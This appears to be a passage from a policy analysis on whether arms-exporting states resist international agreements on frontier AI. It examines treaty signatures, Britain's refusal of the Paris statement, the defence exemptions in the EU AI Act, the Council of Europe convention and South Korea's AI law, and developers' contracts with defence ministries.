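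As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Israel, Britain, Norway and Iceland as signatories that have not ratified. All four signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. The EU ratified in May 2026. South Korea's absence from the treaty is weak evidence of reluctance, because it was not among the 11 states from outside the Council of Europe that joined the negotiations.

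A state's position on autonomous weapons is a poor guide to what it will sign on frontier AI. The relationship between the two ran in one direction at the Bletchley summit and in the opposite direction in Paris, and there was none in New Delhi.

### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, so its refusal to sign in February 2025 was a surprise. According to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a government spokesperson said the text lacked enough practical detail on global governance. The government also said it did not adequately address harder questions about national security.

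These reasons do not appear to reflect an arms maker's interest. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as reproduced by Digital Watch, opens with a note limiting it to "civil applications and use of AI only", so BAE Systems had nothing to lose from a British signature. Britain complained that the text contained too little about security. In keeping with that complaint, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

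The United States also refused to sign. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had warned at the summit against excessive regulation, and British critics suspected that their government was simply following Washington. An unnamed Labour MP told the BBC that Britain had little choice, and that American AI firms might stop cooperating with the institute if Britain seemed too restrictive. This is one politician's opinion, but if it is right, the companies that influenced Britain's decision were AI developers rather than defence firms.

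Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, even though that text does not mention national security and has no plan for global governance, the two concerns Britain had cited when it declined to sign the Paris declaration. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi text, so Britain matched Washington at both summits. However, the two countries voted on opposite sides on autonomous weapons in November 2025.

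### Commitments that stop short of the armed forces

According to the Paris note, the restriction to civil uses followed the approach of previous summits. The Bletchley declaration does not state this restriction, but it does not mention armed forces or weapons either. In Seoul, ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models". That wording would exclude a model that a company built for an army and never released. The scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 also cover only non-military uses.

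So far, defence companies have lost nothing when their governments signed texts on frontier AI. Helsing's drones and the Harpy would be just as legal if every state endorsed all four declarations.

AI developers are more exposed to these agreements than weapons makers are. At the Seoul summit 16 companies, none of them weapons makers, promised to publish how they measure severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver.

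### The exemptions in law, and who wanted them

Three laws on AI have exemptions for defence, and the evidence about their origins varies a good deal.

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The EU kept this exclusion when it amended the article in 2026. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the official justification that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law governs defence. That reasoning leaves military AI to forums such as the Geneva talks.

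The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already left out systems for exclusively military use, and governments then widened the exemption. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) uses leaked minutes of ambassadors' meetings to show how. In November 2022 the French representative told the other ambassadors that they must keep the exclusion of security and defence "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France. Agence Europe's report on the position adopted by the Council, which represents the member states, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, attributed the exemption to the will of "a number of Member States".

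Much of this dispute was about surveillance. As Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that governments could not use national security to take private companies' activities outside EU law. In 2021, governments tried to reverse this ruling through a privacy regulation, using almost the same wording they later put in the AI Act. Their police and intelligence services, which rely on data from telecoms companies, had a clear reason to want this exception.

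Defence startups still benefited from the exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigns on civil liberties, had asked whether an earlier draft would exempt a company that developed a military system without a contract in order to offer it to governments (ECNL 2022). Helsing and Anduril do business in roughly this way. The final clause applies to any entity and to systems a company puts on the market, so it covers them. However, the leaked minutes, as Maggiore and colleagues report them, do not show an arms company asking for this.

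In their *Position paper on the Defence Omnibus* (2025), the German arms makers' trade associations BDLI and BDSV asked for looser EU rules better suited to their sector. By then the AI Act and its exemption had been law for most of a year.

**The Council of Europe convention.** This treaty has the bluntest clause: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) traces the wording to the organisation's 1949 statute, which puts defence outside its remit. Nobody had to lobby for the clause, and a text without it would have exceeded what members had agreed the organisation could do.

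Drafters chose to give the Council of Europe's AI convention a separate clause on national security, under which a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the convention "fraught with caveats", and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the clause as a blanket exemption. Verfassungsblog argues that the governments that had widened the EU's exemption also influenced this one, and that the clause is hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent. According to the explanatory report, security work must still respect human rights law, and a system with both civilian and security uses remains covered for its civilian uses.

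South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and leaves the government to specify by decree which systems qualify. It is not clear who asked for the exclusion. The defence ministry, the intelligence service and arms makers such as Hanwha all had reasons to want it, but lawmakers could also have copied it from the EU's AI Act, which they had studied closely.

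The EU states that asked for the AI Act's exemption do not resist limits on autonomous weapons. France, Sweden and Finland all joined the 2025 call for negotiations on those weapons. The European Parliament wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), but it also approved the AI Act with the exemption. A government can hold both positions if it wants rules for weapons but wants to negotiate them itself, away from EU regulators and judges.

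### When an army is the developer's customer

Frontier AI is moving closer to weapons because its developers now sell to defence ministries. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each, similar in size to Anthropic's. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how strongly a ministry may object when a developer's limits apply to it.

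These ministries mostly buy versions of models that the developers also sell to other customers. The EU AI Act's defence exemption handles this poorly because it refers to AI "systems", while other parts of the same article refer separately to AI "models". A targeting program built for an army is a system for exclusively military use, so it falls outside the Act. But the general-purpose model inside it may be the same one that millions of people use in a chatbot, and the developer's duties under the Act would still apply to that model. A strict rule on the model would therefore affect the army's program despite the exemption.

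Suppose an international agreement required developers to test each new model for the ability to plan cyberattacks, and to withhold or weaken any model that was too capable. A defence ministry might want that ability and ask for an unrestricted version. Its government would then have a reason to demand an exemption, which no government needed at Bletchley.

*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) discusses the movement of AI from military to civilian use. European leaders increasingly treat AI as a strategic capability, like energy and semiconductors. A government that sees AI this way is likely to judge limits on models partly by their effect on its armed forces.

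Some proposals would test whether governments will accept limits that also cover military AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its examples include launching nuclear weapons and killing people without meaningful human control, so a single agreement would cover both autonomous weapons and frontier AI. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Such a cap leaves no obvious room for a defence exemption, because a model that an army trains in secret could be as dangerous as a commercial one.

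Limits on use and limits on development would therefore meet different opponents. Governments could accept a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons without changing any contracts, though France, Britain and the United States voted against a weaker text on that subject in December 2025. A cap on training would hit developers first, then the ministries that had planned around their next model, and then arms makers, mainly those whose products depend on large models.

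### Three predictions

If arms industries begin to matter for frontier AI, large exporters should sign agreements but insist on leaving defence out. The prediction would fail if one of them ratified an agreement that covered its own military AI, which none has done. Britain and Israel signed a convention that excludes defence, and South Korea excluded defence from its own law. But Iceland, which has no army, signed the same convention, so the table cannot show that exporters cared more about the exclusion.

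The leaked EU minutes are a better test because they list the governments that asked for a wider exemption. Four EU members are among the world's ten largest arms exporters, and two of them, France and Italy, argued for it. So did seven of the other 23 members. That is 50 per cent against 30 per cent, but the difference would disappear if either France or Italy had not argued for the exemption. The prediction rests on one negotiation, which was largely about police surveillance.

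Exporters should also prefer non-binding texts, but Britain and Israel fit this prediction poorly. In September 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe convention, the only binding agreement in the table. Five months later it refused to sign the Paris statement, which would have created no legal duties. Israel also signed the convention but was missing from the early lists of Paris signatories.

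Neither Britain nor Israel has ratified the convention, but neither have Norway and Iceland, so the lack of ratification does not support the prediction. Of the signatories, only the EU has ratified, and the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force. Norway went further than the others in one respect, by declaring that it would apply the convention's principles in full to private companies. That would not burden Kongsberg, since the convention leaves out defence. With only three large exporters and one treaty to compare, the evidence does not show that exporters behave differently from other countries.

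The remaining prediction is that resistance will be strongest in states that have their own frontier developer or whose defence ministry buys from one. Of the eight states in the table, only Britain is home to a leading frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. Britain was also the only one of the eight to refuse publicly to sign in Paris. But DeepMind was already in London when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, so its presence cannot explain why the government changed its mind. By February 2025, both Britain and the United States had new governments, the American one a few weeks old.

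Having leading AI developers does not predict a country's position well. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit text, while France and China signed it, so two of the four countries with leading developers resisted. Defence contracts are no better a predictor, because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers came five months after the American refusal. South Korea has several developers, somewhat behind the leaders, and signed all four summit texts.

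The prediction does better where a rule would have restricted a company. In November 2023, about two weeks after signing the Bletchley declaration, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding duties on general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both firms had argued against strict rules. The AI Act still put duties on the developers. France and Germany later called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, although France is the world's second-largest arms exporter. The AI Act dispute is therefore one clear case in favour of the prediction, and it concerns an industry that at the time sold very little to armies.
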